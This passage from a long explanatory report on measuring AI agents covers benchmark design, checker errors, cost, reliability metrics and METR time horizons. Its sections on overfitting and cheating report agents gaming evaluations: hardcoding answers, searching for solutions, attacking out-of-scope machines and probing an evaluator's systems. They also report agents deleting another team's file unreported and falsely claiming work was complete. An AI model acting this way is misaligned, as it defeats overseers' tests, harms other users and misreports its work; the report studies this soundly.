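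The experiment would also need many tasks and repeated runs of each. Liu and Han calculate that comparing two harnesses on 45 tasks gives only about a 50% chance of detecting a 13-point difference, while 445 tasks give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about five points. Testing four models in four harnesses, with three runs on each of 450 tasks, would take 21,600 runs. That is realistic, since Zheng and colleagues carried out 22,050.

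Such an experiment can show how much of a difference in performance comes from the model and how much from the harness. It can't divide the ability to act in the same way, because neither a model nor a harness can book a flight without the other. "Agent" is therefore best applied to the combination, and a developer who wants to credit the model for better performance should show that the advantage remains when the harness is changed.

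## What benchmark scores show about an agent

Researchers compare models, harnesses and groups of agents by their benchmark scores. A high score can come from pursuing goals well, but also from skill at one kind of task or from familiarity with the test. An airline that takes a score of 60% as a measure of how well an agent pursues goals may therefore be misled.

### The parts of an agent benchmark

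An agent benchmark needs a task, a starting state, a set of tools, a budget and a checker. In a test of the airline agent, the task is a passenger's request to fly on Thursday. The starting state is a database in which the passenger has a basic economy ticket for Tuesday, and the testers restore it before every run. The budget limits the agent's turns, tokens or time. The checker is usually a program that compares the final database with the correct one. The agent's score is the share of tasks it passes.

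Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark for command-line work, has the same parts. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.0*, each task runs in its own container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. A person writes a working solution in advance, which shows that the task is possible. When the agent stops, tests check the state of the container.

### Checking the final state or judging the trajectory

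A final-state check lets the agent reach the goal by any route, including one the test's designers didn't think of. Testers can also repeat the check later. Since version 3.0, the Terminal-Bench team has copied the agent's finished files into a second container and tested them there, so it can regrade old runs after correcting a test.

However, two trajectories that end in the same state always get the same score. If the airline agent opens three other passengers' records while looking for the right booking, it still passes, because reading a record doesn't change the database. Very different failures can also get the same score. Kapoor and colleagues point out that benchmarks for web agents give zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

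Judging the trajectory can catch these differences, but the judge, usually another language model, has to read a long record of steps and may miss a fault or penalise an unusual but valid route. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods on most of its tasks. Programs give zero to any run that crashes, runs out of time or produces no readable output. A language model then grades the remaining runs on the files they produced, the steps they took and the state they left behind.

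### Scores in late 2026

Agents' Last Exam tests long professional tasks, such as turning a company's annual report into structured data, calculating legal fees from a billing register or laying out a circuit board. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes 122 public tasks from 55 branches of industry, graded by programs against hidden reference answers. In a newer list on the page for Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest pass rate at 47.5%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9%, a difference of less than one task. If the 122 tasks were a random sample of such work, the 95% margin of error on the top score would be about nine percentage points either way, so the ranking is weak evidence of which leading model is better.

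Agents' Last Exam also reports an average grade that includes partial credit. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 45.9% of the tasks outright but had an average grade of 77.4%. Partial credit is informative when incomplete work is still useful, such as a report that lacks one table. It would be misleading for an airline agent that cancels a ticket and then fails to book another, because the passenger is worse off than before.

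ShellBench, which the OpenClaw Foundation released on 24 November 2026, tests agents on everyday office work. Agents receive short requests and work with untidy collections of emails, calendars, spreadsheets and receipts. *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that the best of 13 models fully completed only about 60 of the 100 tasks. Leaving out information caused 51% of the failures, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already found it. An airline agent would make the same mistake if it read that a new ticket was non-refundable but didn't tell the passenger, and a check of the database would not detect the omission.

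One model's results on several tests show how much a score depends on the tasks.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| SlopCode Bench | Software whose requirements keep changing | 31.6% |
| Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Long professional tasks | 42.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Recent command-line tasks | 58.2% |
| ShellBench | Everyday office tasks | 62.5% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | Scientific research workflows | 68.1% |
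| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Older command-line tasks | 87.4% |

The tests did not all use the same harness and effort settings, but these differences are unlikely to explain a range of 56 points. An estimate of the model's general ability to act based on only one of these scores would depend heavily on which test was chosen.

### How quickly Terminal-Bench wears out

Developers improve their agents until a benchmark no longer separates good ones from better ones. The history of Terminal-Bench shows how fast this happens.

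| Version | Released | Tasks | Main change | A leading score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2025 | 80 | First release | 52% in June 2025 |
| 2.0 | November 2025 | 89 | Harder tasks | 76.0% with GPT-5.4 |
| 2.1 | May 2026 | 89 | 28 tasks repaired | 87.4% with GPT-6 Astra |
| 3.0 | July 2026 | 74 | New set of tasks | 34.4% at launch with GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 4.0 | August 2026 | 66 | 8 tasks removed, about 20 repaired | 64.8% with Claude Opus 5.5 |

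Version 2.0 was meant to keep the best models below 50%. Within ten months of its release, GPT-6 Astra had reached 87.4% on the repaired version, 2.1. Scores that high understated real differences between models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were only 4.9 points apart on version 2.1 but 12.7 points apart on version 3.0. Fable 5 itself scored 83.8% on version 2.1 and 33.8% on version 3.0, with no change to the model.

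Low scores at launch are partly deliberate. Scientists proposed 920 tasks for Terminal-Bench-Science, a related test of research work, and only 70 passed review. The Terminal-Bench team rejected tasks that the best systems could already solve easily. Claude Opus 5 led with 30.0% in August 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since reached 68.1%. The 30.0% score reflects how hard the reviewers made the test, not how much of a scientist's work agents could do.

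The top score can likewise rise because models improve or because the test gets easier. Between versions 3.0 and 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team gave every task an eight-hour time limit, which almost no leading model reaches. It also removed two tasks that every current model solved in all five attempts, two that models refused to do, two whose solutions had become public, and two with unresolved technical problems. Fable 5 scored 10.7 points higher on the new version, but GPT-5.6 Sol gained 2.9 and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 2.2. Most of the 30-point rise in the leading score therefore came from newer models.

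Readers can now tell from Terminal-Bench's version numbers which results are comparable. If the first number changes, the tasks or the agent's working conditions have changed, and testers have to run the agents again. If only the second number changes, only the checkers have changed, and testers can regrade the old results. The best score on version 4.1 is already 71.2%.

### Faulty checkers and impossible tasks

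Terminal-Bench (2026) announced 28 repairs in version 2.1, six months after version 2.0 came out. The repairs affected almost a third of the test, although people had verified every task before release. Nine tasks relied on outside software or websites that had since changed. Eight allowed too little time, memory or computing power for even the designers' own solutions to finish every time. In others, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task required a query for PostgreSQL, a database program, but its tests were written for the dialect of another program, Spark.

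The repairs raised the scores of 12 out of 14 combinations of model and harness, by up to 12.1 points. They also reversed the ranking of two harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6, which had scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 62.9% in a simpler harness called Terminus 2. After the repairs, it scored 70.1% in Claude Code and 63.8% in Terminus 2. A developer who chose a harness based on the original scores would have picked the one that did worse on the corrected test.

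A simple calculation shows why checker errors matter most near the top of the scale. If an agent really completes a share p of the tasks, and the checker rejects a share r of correct results and accepts a share a of wrong ones, the reported score is

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a.

If r is 10% and a is 5%, an agent that completes 80% of the tasks scores 73%. An agent that completes all of them scores 90%, and its developers can't honestly raise that score.

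The software around an agent can also lower its score. In three of the benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, agents met an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in roughly 40% of the tasks they failed. They would have failed some of those tasks anyway, so the obstacles caused a smaller share of the failures. A benchmark's instructions can conflict with the harness's. In AssistantBench, a test of web research, an agent is supposed to return a blank answer if it can't find the information, but one harness's instructions were to answer anyway and set a marker to "false". Some models then returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the checker marked the explanation wrong.

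### Overfitting to visible examples

A developer who can see some of a test's examples may build an agent that handles those and little else. Wang and colleagues measured this overfitting by having coding agents build other agents. In ten of the 25 tasks, the coding agent had to create an agent from a written request. In another ten it had to add features to an existing agent, and in the remaining five it had to raise a working agent's benchmark score. For the first two kinds of task, the coding agent could test its work on two examples, and the researchers then graded the finished agent on six hidden cases.

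Scores on the visible examples were very misleading. Of the 50 runs that created an agent from scratch, 11 finished with at least 90 out of 100 on those examples but averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases. One of these 11 agents had its two examples written directly into its code. The most successful builder, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged only 19.1 on the hidden cases.

This gap may reflect more than overfitting, because the hidden cases also covered parts of the request that the examples left out. A builder that did well on the examples might have ignored the rest of the request. The five benchmark tasks give a better measure of overfitting, since their visible and hidden cases came from the same pool. On those tasks, the builders gained an average of 13.1 points on the visible cases and 1.8 on the hidden ones.

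Chance could explain some of that difference, because Wang and colleagues kept the version of each agent with the best visible score, and the best of several noisy scores is usually a lucky one. But luck doesn't explain the design of the agent that DeepSeek-V4-Pro built for PinchBench, one of the five benchmarks. The agent searched each request for keywords and followed a prepared plan for the matching type of visible task. It gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones.

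Reading the code would not have shown which agents worked. A language model graded the source code of the agents built from scratch. Excluding the weakest builder's agents, the agents that scored zero on the hidden cases averaged 44.2 for code quality, and the others averaged 45.8. The builders' own reports were also unreliable. In six of 42 final reports on newly created agents, the builder claimed that work was complete when its records contradicted this.

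In a smaller experiment on translating scientific documents, giving builders two examples instead of none raised the average hidden score from zero to 34.3, but four examples were no better than two. An airline that commissions an agent should therefore keep a varied set of requests that the developer never sees, instead of just supplying more examples.

An agent's prompt can also contain test material by accident. Kapoor and colleagues found that a ready-made agent in τ-bench's official code contained worked examples taken from the test. They noticed only after paying for a full set of runs, and had to discard the results.

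### Unreported cost

Benchmark tables often omit the cost of running each agent, so readers can't tell whether a cheaper one would have done nearly as well. On ShellBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.5% at $1.01 per run, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 61.4% at 17 cents. An airline handling a million requests a year would care more about the sixfold difference in price than the 1.1-point difference in score, which could easily be chance.

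Price is an unstable measure of efficiency, however. In the results listed in Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the same two models tied at 58.2%. Testing GPT-6 Astra cost $3,300 and testing GPT-6.1 Sol cost $600, though each used about 1.5 billion tokens. The difference came almost entirely from OpenAI's price per token, which the company can change at any time. It cut the price of an earlier model, o3, by 80% after release. Reports should therefore give both the cost and the number of tokens.

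Cost also affects which agents researchers test. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one web-browsing benchmark because they expected the runs to cost about $20,000.

### Cheating

An agent can pass a test by taking a shortcut that the test's designers meant to rule out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for this in tests where models must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as reaching the goal in an unintended way through an action that is outside the task's scope or against the rules. All the models tested sometimes tried to cheat. They searched the internet for solutions, attacked machines that weren't part of the exercise and probed the testing software for the answer.

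AISI calls its figures a lower bound, because the language model that reviewed the records could miss cases. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones, and AISI says this suggests that a model's training matters a great deal. Asking the models whether they had cheated was unreliable, because they didn't always admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

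Faulty tasks can also lead models to cheat. AISI set up one task incorrectly, which made it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. This did no damage but set off a security alert.

In December 2026, Gray Swan, a security company, launched a public comparison of how often agents cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in storage shared by several teams. One agent deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

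The cheating rates ranged from 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, cheated in 8.0%, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates, which fits AISI's view that training methods matter. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether an action that Gray Swan counts as cheating was a reasonable reading of the instructions.

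Readers can't use these rates to correct a score on another benchmark. An agent that cheats in 8% of Gray Swan's runs may cheat more or less often elsewhere, and an attempt to cheat may fail. Testers have to review the passing runs on the benchmark whose score they want to correct. If 60 of 100 runs pass and 9 of those used a forbidden shortcut, the corrected success rate is 51%, assuming that those 9 would otherwise have failed.

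Some shortcuts are hard to classify. NIST, the US standards agency, uses the term "solution contamination" when an agent uses information that would not be available in the real situation the test imitates. Sun and colleagues found coding agents reading the correct fix in a project's later history. That counts as solution contamination, because a programmer fixing a new fault has no such history to read. Reading the project's manual would be fine, since a programmer would do that too.

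Terminal-Bench gives agents internet access and tells them not to look for solutions online, an instruction it describes as surprisingly effective. AISI's results are a reason not to rely on instructions alone. Terminal-Bench also runs a "cheating agent" on each new task before accepting it, to test whether the checker can be fooled, and keeps the checker in a separate container that the agent can't reach.

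### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Kapoor and colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard to address several of these problems. It runs different agents through one shared system, which records every model call and its tokens and cost. Before the leaderboard, only two of the project's nine benchmarks had results for four or more of its nine models in the same harness. The shared system also splits the work among hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours. Kapoor and colleagues used it for 21,730 runs in programming, web browsing, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000 in total.

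The leaderboard plots accuracy against cost and marks the *Pareto frontier*, the agents that give the best accuracy for a given budget. The most expensive run was on the frontier in only one of nine benchmarks. On a web-browsing test, one combination of model and harness cost $171 and another cost $1,577, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for dollar cost in one of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier for tokens used in three.

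Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to search the agents' logs for predefined types of behaviour and checked a sample of its findings by hand. In eight cases, an agent found the benchmark's answers online. Other agents wrote plausible results directly into their code so that it would pass the tests. In the airline benchmark, some agents paid for a flight with the wrong credit card.

The log searches also showed that, on each benchmark examined, runs in which the agent corrected a failed tool call or a missed instruction were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to succeed. Correcting a mistake is closer to agency than a pass rate is, because it is a response to the consequences of an action. But the comparison doesn't prove that the corrections caused the success, because mistakes on easy tasks may also be easier to correct.

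The study's models date from 2025, so its accuracy figures are out of date. The case for reading logs has become stronger since then, because no remedy based only on final scores would have caught the wrong credit cards or the copied answers.

### Features with many tests and features with few

Lassiter and Bent object that the leaderboard's benchmarks measure particular skills, such as solving competitive programming problems, rather than the features that make a system an agent. They describe the benchmarks fairly, but the leaderboard was meant to make existing tests more trustworthy, not to define agency.

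Their survey shows where tests are plentiful. For navigation alone it covers six kinds of task, from reaching a set of coordinates to following a sound. Many navigation tests use a measure called success weighted by path length:

SPL = (1/N) Σᵢ Sᵢ ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here N is the number of attempts, Sᵢ is 1 if attempt i succeeds and 0 if it fails, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest route, and pᵢ is the length of the route the agent took. An agent that walks 20 metres to its goal when the shortest route is 10 metres gets 0.5 for that attempt. The score therefore partly reflects the quality of the trajectory, without a judge having to read it. An airline could count tool calls instead of metres, but it would need to know the shortest safe sequence for each request and make sure that agents couldn't score higher by skipping an identity check.

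Tool use is also well covered. One benchmark in the survey, MultiCAT-Bench, has ten measures of whether an agent called the right tools with the right arguments. All ten compare the agent's calls with a reference answer. An agent could do well on them by recognising which tool calls a request needs, without having to change its plan when a tool returns something unexpected.

Other features, including temporal coherence, autonomy and learning from experience, have far fewer tests of their own. Of the 19 other benchmarks listed on Snorkel AI's page for Terminal-Bench 2.1, only Continual Learning Bench is designed to measure whether an agent improves over a sequence of tasks. Most tests restore the starting state and clear the agent's memory before each task, which makes results easier to compare but prevents the agent from learning from one task to the next.

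This imbalance has a practical cause. A program can check in seconds whether an agent called the right function, but testing whether the agent remembers a passenger's preference after a month requires waiting a month or simulating one realistically.

### What a test of agency would need

A test of agency has to show that the agent succeeded because it responded to the results of its actions. The easiest check is to run each task again with the results hidden, so that every tool call returns only "done". If an airline agent books correctly in 70% of ordinary runs and 65% of runs with hidden results, the test mostly measures what the model could work out from the request. Benchmark designers should drop tasks that an agent passes without seeing any results, or report them separately.

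The test should also change what the tools do partway through some runs, as the causal definition of an agent suggests. The comparison would be with a program that keeps following the plan that worked before the change. If S is the agent's success rate in ordinary runs, S′ its rate after the change, and F the rate of the fixed plan after the change, then

adaptation = (S′ − F) / (S − F).

If an agent succeeded in 80% of ordinary runs and 60% of changed runs, and the fixed plan succeeded in 20% of changed runs, the agent would score 40/60, or about 0.67. The changes would have to differ from run to run and stay private, because developers could otherwise train a model to expect them. A person would also have to solve each changed task to show that it is still possible.

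A separate set of tasks could test memory and learning by making later requests depend on earlier ones. A passenger might say on Monday that they can't take early flights, then ask on Friday for "the usual" trip. Testers would compare the scores of an agent that keeps its notes and a copy whose notes they have erased. The difference would measure how much the notes helped.

For all of these runs, testers should publish the number of times a person stepped in, the cost, and any rules the agent broke on the way to a correct result, and list these figures next to the success rate instead of combining them into one score. An airline whose systems rarely change might reasonably choose an agent that completes tasks very well but adapts poorly, while an airline that replaces its booking software every year should not.

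## Whether agents are reliable enough to work over many steps

An airline can't decide from an 80% pass rate on test requests alone whether to let its agent handle bookings unattended. The score is an average, so it doesn't show whether the agent fails on the same requests each time. It also doesn't show how well the agent handles requests much longer than those in the test. Success rates have risen quickly with each generation of models, but researchers disagree about how much reliability has risen with them.

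### How errors accumulate

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and one mistake ruins the task. It then completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, it completes a 100-step task 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% of the time. To complete 80% of 100-step tasks, it would have to get 99.78% of its steps right.

The steps are rarely independent, however, because an agent reads the results of its actions and can repair a mistake. If it makes an error in a share e of its steps and repairs a share r of those errors in time, it completes n steps with probability

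(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If an agent makes an error on 1% of steps (e) and repairs 80% of its errors (r), it completes 100 steps about 82% of the time. Kirgis (2025), who works on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, reported that agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could check a possible solution, though such tasks may also be easier in other ways. Some errors, such as cancelling a ticket too early, can't be repaired.

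Dependence between steps can also make an agent less reliable. A wrong date in the third step stays in the agent's history and can cause errors in the fourth and fifth. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, similarly warn against multiplying the reliabilities of a system's parts, because agents that run on the same model tend to fail together. If an agent and its checker each miss 5% of problems independently, only 0.25% get past both, but if they miss the same problems, 5% still do.

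Tasks also differ in difficulty. If an airline's agent never errs on half of its requests and gets 98% of steps right on the rest, it averages 99% per step. It would complete about 57% of 100-step requests, rather than the 37% expected if every step had a 99% chance of success. An average per-step rate therefore predicts success on long tasks poorly, so researchers have to measure that success by running whole tasks repeatedly.

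### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Two measures summarise repeated runs: pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Yao and colleagues used pass^k in τ-bench because an airline has to treat every passenger correctly.

If an agent succeeds 80% of the time on every task, then over eight runs

pass@8 = 1 − 0.2⁸ ≈ 99.9997%

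pass^8 = 0.8⁸ ≈ 16.8%.

Other agents with the same average can have very different results.

| Agent with an 80% average | pass@8 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds 80% of the time on every task | Almost 100% | 16.8% |
| Always succeeds on 60% of tasks, and half the time on the rest | 99.8% | 60.2% |
| Always succeeds on 80% of tasks, and never on the rest | 80% | 80% |

The airline would be better off with the agent in the last row, because the airline could find out which requests that agent can't handle and send them to an employee. With the agent in the first row, any request might fail.

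Real agents fall in between. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, ran a GPT-5 agent several times on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed tasks, its average success rate would be about 50% and its pass^8 about 33%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same average but a pass^8 of 0.4%.

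### The Princeton measures of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University paper released in February 2026 and later presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, develops a fuller set of measures. They draw on engineering practice in aviation, nuclear power and car manufacturing, where an average success rate is not enough to certify a system.

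| Dimension | Question | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when it repeats a task? | Its results, the types and order of its actions, and its use of resources |
| Robustness | Does it still succeed when conditions change? | Its success rate with faulty tools, new data formats or reworded requests, divided by its normal rate |
| Predictability | Does its confidence match its results? | Its stated confidence, compared with whether it succeeded |
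| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how badly? | The share of tasks with a violation, and how severe the violations were |

For consistency of results, let p̂ₜ be the share of runs that succeed on task t, and T the number of tasks. The score is

C = (1/T) Σₜ (2p̂ₜ − 1)².

If an agent handles a refund request correctly in three of five runs, that task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. A task it always completes or always fails scores 1. Two agents that both succeed in 60% of runs could therefore score 0.04 and 1.

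The main measure of predictability is based on the Brier score, a standard way of grading forecasts. If cᵢ is the agent's stated confidence on task i, and yᵢ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the score is

B = 1 − (1/T) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)².

Suppose an agent claims 90% confidence on ten requests and gets eight right. Each success contributes a squared error of 0.01 and each failure 0.81, so B = 1 − (0.08 + 1.62)/10 = 0.83. If it had claimed 80% every time, its confidence would have matched its overall success rate, which is called calibration, but B would have risen only to 0.84. An agent that claimed 95% on the eight successes and 20% on the two failures would score 0.99. Telling likely successes from likely failures in this way is called discrimination, and an airline needs an agent whose confidence does this to know which requests to pass to an employee.

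The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The Princeton researchers report safety separately, because an average could hide the great damage an agent does 1% of the time if it behaves well the other 99%.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and reasoning in several steps. The other was τ-bench's airline test, cut from 50 tasks to the 26 without known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also reworded each task in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20%, and changed the format of the data that tools returned. They removed deliberate randomness from a model's output where its settings allowed, so the agents may be less consistent in ordinary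 use.

Reliability improved much less than accuracy over those 24 months. It rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. The separate measures changed unevenly:

- Agents usually chose the same types of action in each run but varied their order, and their use of tokens and computing power fluctuated widely.
- Most agents coped well with broken tools and new data formats, yet many still did worse when someone reworded the request.
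- Calibration improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse.
- Recent models broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more ways of solving a task, so its runs differ more.

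### How closely reliability follows accuracy

Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the scores. The newest models it covers are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, so it doesn't include the leading models of late 2026. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA.

The least accurate of the 15 agents succeeded in 16.7% of runs and scored 0.69 for reliability. The most accurate succeeded in 80.0% and scored 0.85. Reliability rose less than accuracy, but the two were strongly correlated across all 15 agents, with a correlation of about 0.92.

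Part of this correlation comes from the Brier score. An agent that claims 100% confidence on every task gets a score equal to its accuracy, so it can score higher by succeeding more often, without getting any better at predicting when it will fail. Consistency depends less on accuracy. The overall consistency score was 0.72 for the least accurate agent and 0.77 for the most accurate.

Consistency also looks better in the tracker's figures than in the researchers' description of it as low. The most accurate agent scored 0.85 for consistency of results. It would have scored about 0.49 over five runs if it had succeeded 80% of the time on every task, so its failures must have been mostly on the same tasks. Two runs of the same task would have different results about 9% of the time. That compares with 32% if every task were equally uncertain, but 9% is still too often for an airline that changes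 thousands of bookings a day.

An agent can also score well on this formula by failing consistently. The least accurate agent scored 0.80 for consistency of results, while an agent that succeeded in 66.5% of runs scored 0.69. This may partly explain why small models did so well. An airline choosing between agents should look at pass^k, which counts only consistent success.

Some people object that reliability doesn't need separate measures, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. The Princeton researchers agree that this holds for a model that never fails, but point out that current models still fail often on realistic tasks and that developers keep introducing harder ones. Two agents with the same accuracy may also fail differently, one on a known set of tasks and the other at random. This is a good reply, but it leaves open how dependable agents become on tasks that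 stay the same.

### Time horizons

METR's measurements help with that question, because they relate success to the length of a task. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task at which it succeeds half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. It is a measure of difficulty, not of how long the agent runs. METR times people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs the agent several times on each, and fits the curve

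P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the task's length, h is the time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

By May 2026, the best models were too capable for METR's tasks, and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in a year.

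The horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, and an analysis by METR (2026) implies an 80% horizon of just over an hour.

A simple model of why success falls with task length assumes a constant failure rate per unit of time, like the 1% chance of error per step. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks of length h succeeds with probability 2^(−t/h) on tasks of length t. The table compares this model with the type of curve METR uses, based on the two published horizons for GPT-5. The 90% and 99% values on the curve are extrapolations.

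| Success rate | Horizon with a constant failure rate | Horizon on METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 30 seconds |

GPT-5 failed on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate predicts. One explanation is that the risk of failure is highest early in a task, for example when the agent misunderstands the request. Another is that some tasks are hard for the model whatever their length. GPT-5 always passed some tasks and always failed others, which supports the second explanation. METR also tried a curve that lets the failure rate rise or fall with time. It predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the usual curve.

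METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Even the 80% horizon is read from a fitted curve rather than measured separately, as METR (2026) explains in a note on the method's limits. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a model that improves on very hard tasks can end up with a lower 80% horizon.

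If the shape of GPT-5's curve stayed the same as the horizon grew, each doubling of the horizon would cut the odds of failure on a task of fixed length by about 43%. Success on 25-minute tasks would rise from 80% to 99% after nearly six doublings, or about 20 months at the current rate. Agents would eventually become dependable on today's tasks, but people who gave them longer tasks as they improved might see no improvement in reliability.

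### Criticisms of time horizons

The estimates for the best models have always depended on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks were in the most important range of lengths, mostly in cybersecurity and machine learning, areas in which AI companies specifically train their models. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 that January, and the November update adds longer ones. But a few tasks could still change the estimates a great deal. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven.

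The estimated horizon also depends on which curve is fitted to the results. When METR changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the changed results were better, because the curve could now drop more steeply. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 models and 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for the models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

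The times people take to complete the tasks are another source of error, since people differ and some fail to finish. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in these times could change a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much better established than any single model's horizon.

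Cheating has made some horizons almost impossible to measure. R&D World reports that GPT-5.6 Sol had a horizon of 11.3 hours if METR counted its cheating attempts as failures, and more than 270 hours if METR counted them as successes. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. METR (2026) said the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating, and did not consider any of the figures robust.

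Critics also doubt that the horizons apply to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For 1 September 2026, a projection in METR's style gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal estimate (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about nine minutes). But the 26.7 hours is an extrapolation from another index of model capabilities, not a METR measurement, and the companies' own tasks may differ from METR's in more than messiness. Naam's figures are good evidence against applying a projected horizon to everyday research, but weaker evidence that METR's measurements are wrong.

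METR largely agrees about everyday work. It describes its tasks as cleaner than real jobs, and compares the times people took on them to those of a new employee or contractor who doesn't know the project. In earlier work, it found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when it graded their work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. The November update included tasks that require judgement, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. METR's staff found none of the models' evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring the arguments. Epoch AI, a research group, had a similar result with its own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

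### Proposals from reliability engineering

In September 2026, Pan and colleagues proposed that developers treat agents the way engineers treat aircraft or power stations. In their view, developers who claim an agent is reliable must define failure, describe the conditions the claim covers, and provide evidence from those conditions, so "99% reliable" is not enough. An airline might instead claim that its agent makes fewer than one wrong booking per 1,000 requests from passengers writing in English, under the current fare rules and with the current tools. If the airline changed the model, the prompt or a tool, it would have to retest whatever the change affected.

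Before release, developers would list how each part can fail, with the cause, warning signs and a safeguard for each failure. An airline might list an out-of-date fare table, detect it by comparing prices with the booking system, and block payment when they differ. Developers would then run accelerated tests, which use corrupted data, broken tools and large numbers of requests to produce rare failures sooner. An independent program that the agent could not switch off would check the agent's actions before they took effect.

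After release, developers would record every failure, correct its cause and check whether the failure rate fell. This requires a count of how much the agent was used. If an airline found 12 wrong bookings in 10,000 requests in January and nine in 5,000 in February, the number of failures fell but the rate rose from 1.2 to 1.8 per 1,000. Pan and colleagues illustrate the method with self-driving cars. They model the number of times a company's cars left autonomous mode in month t as

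Nₜ ~ Poisson(exp(α + βt) · xₜ),

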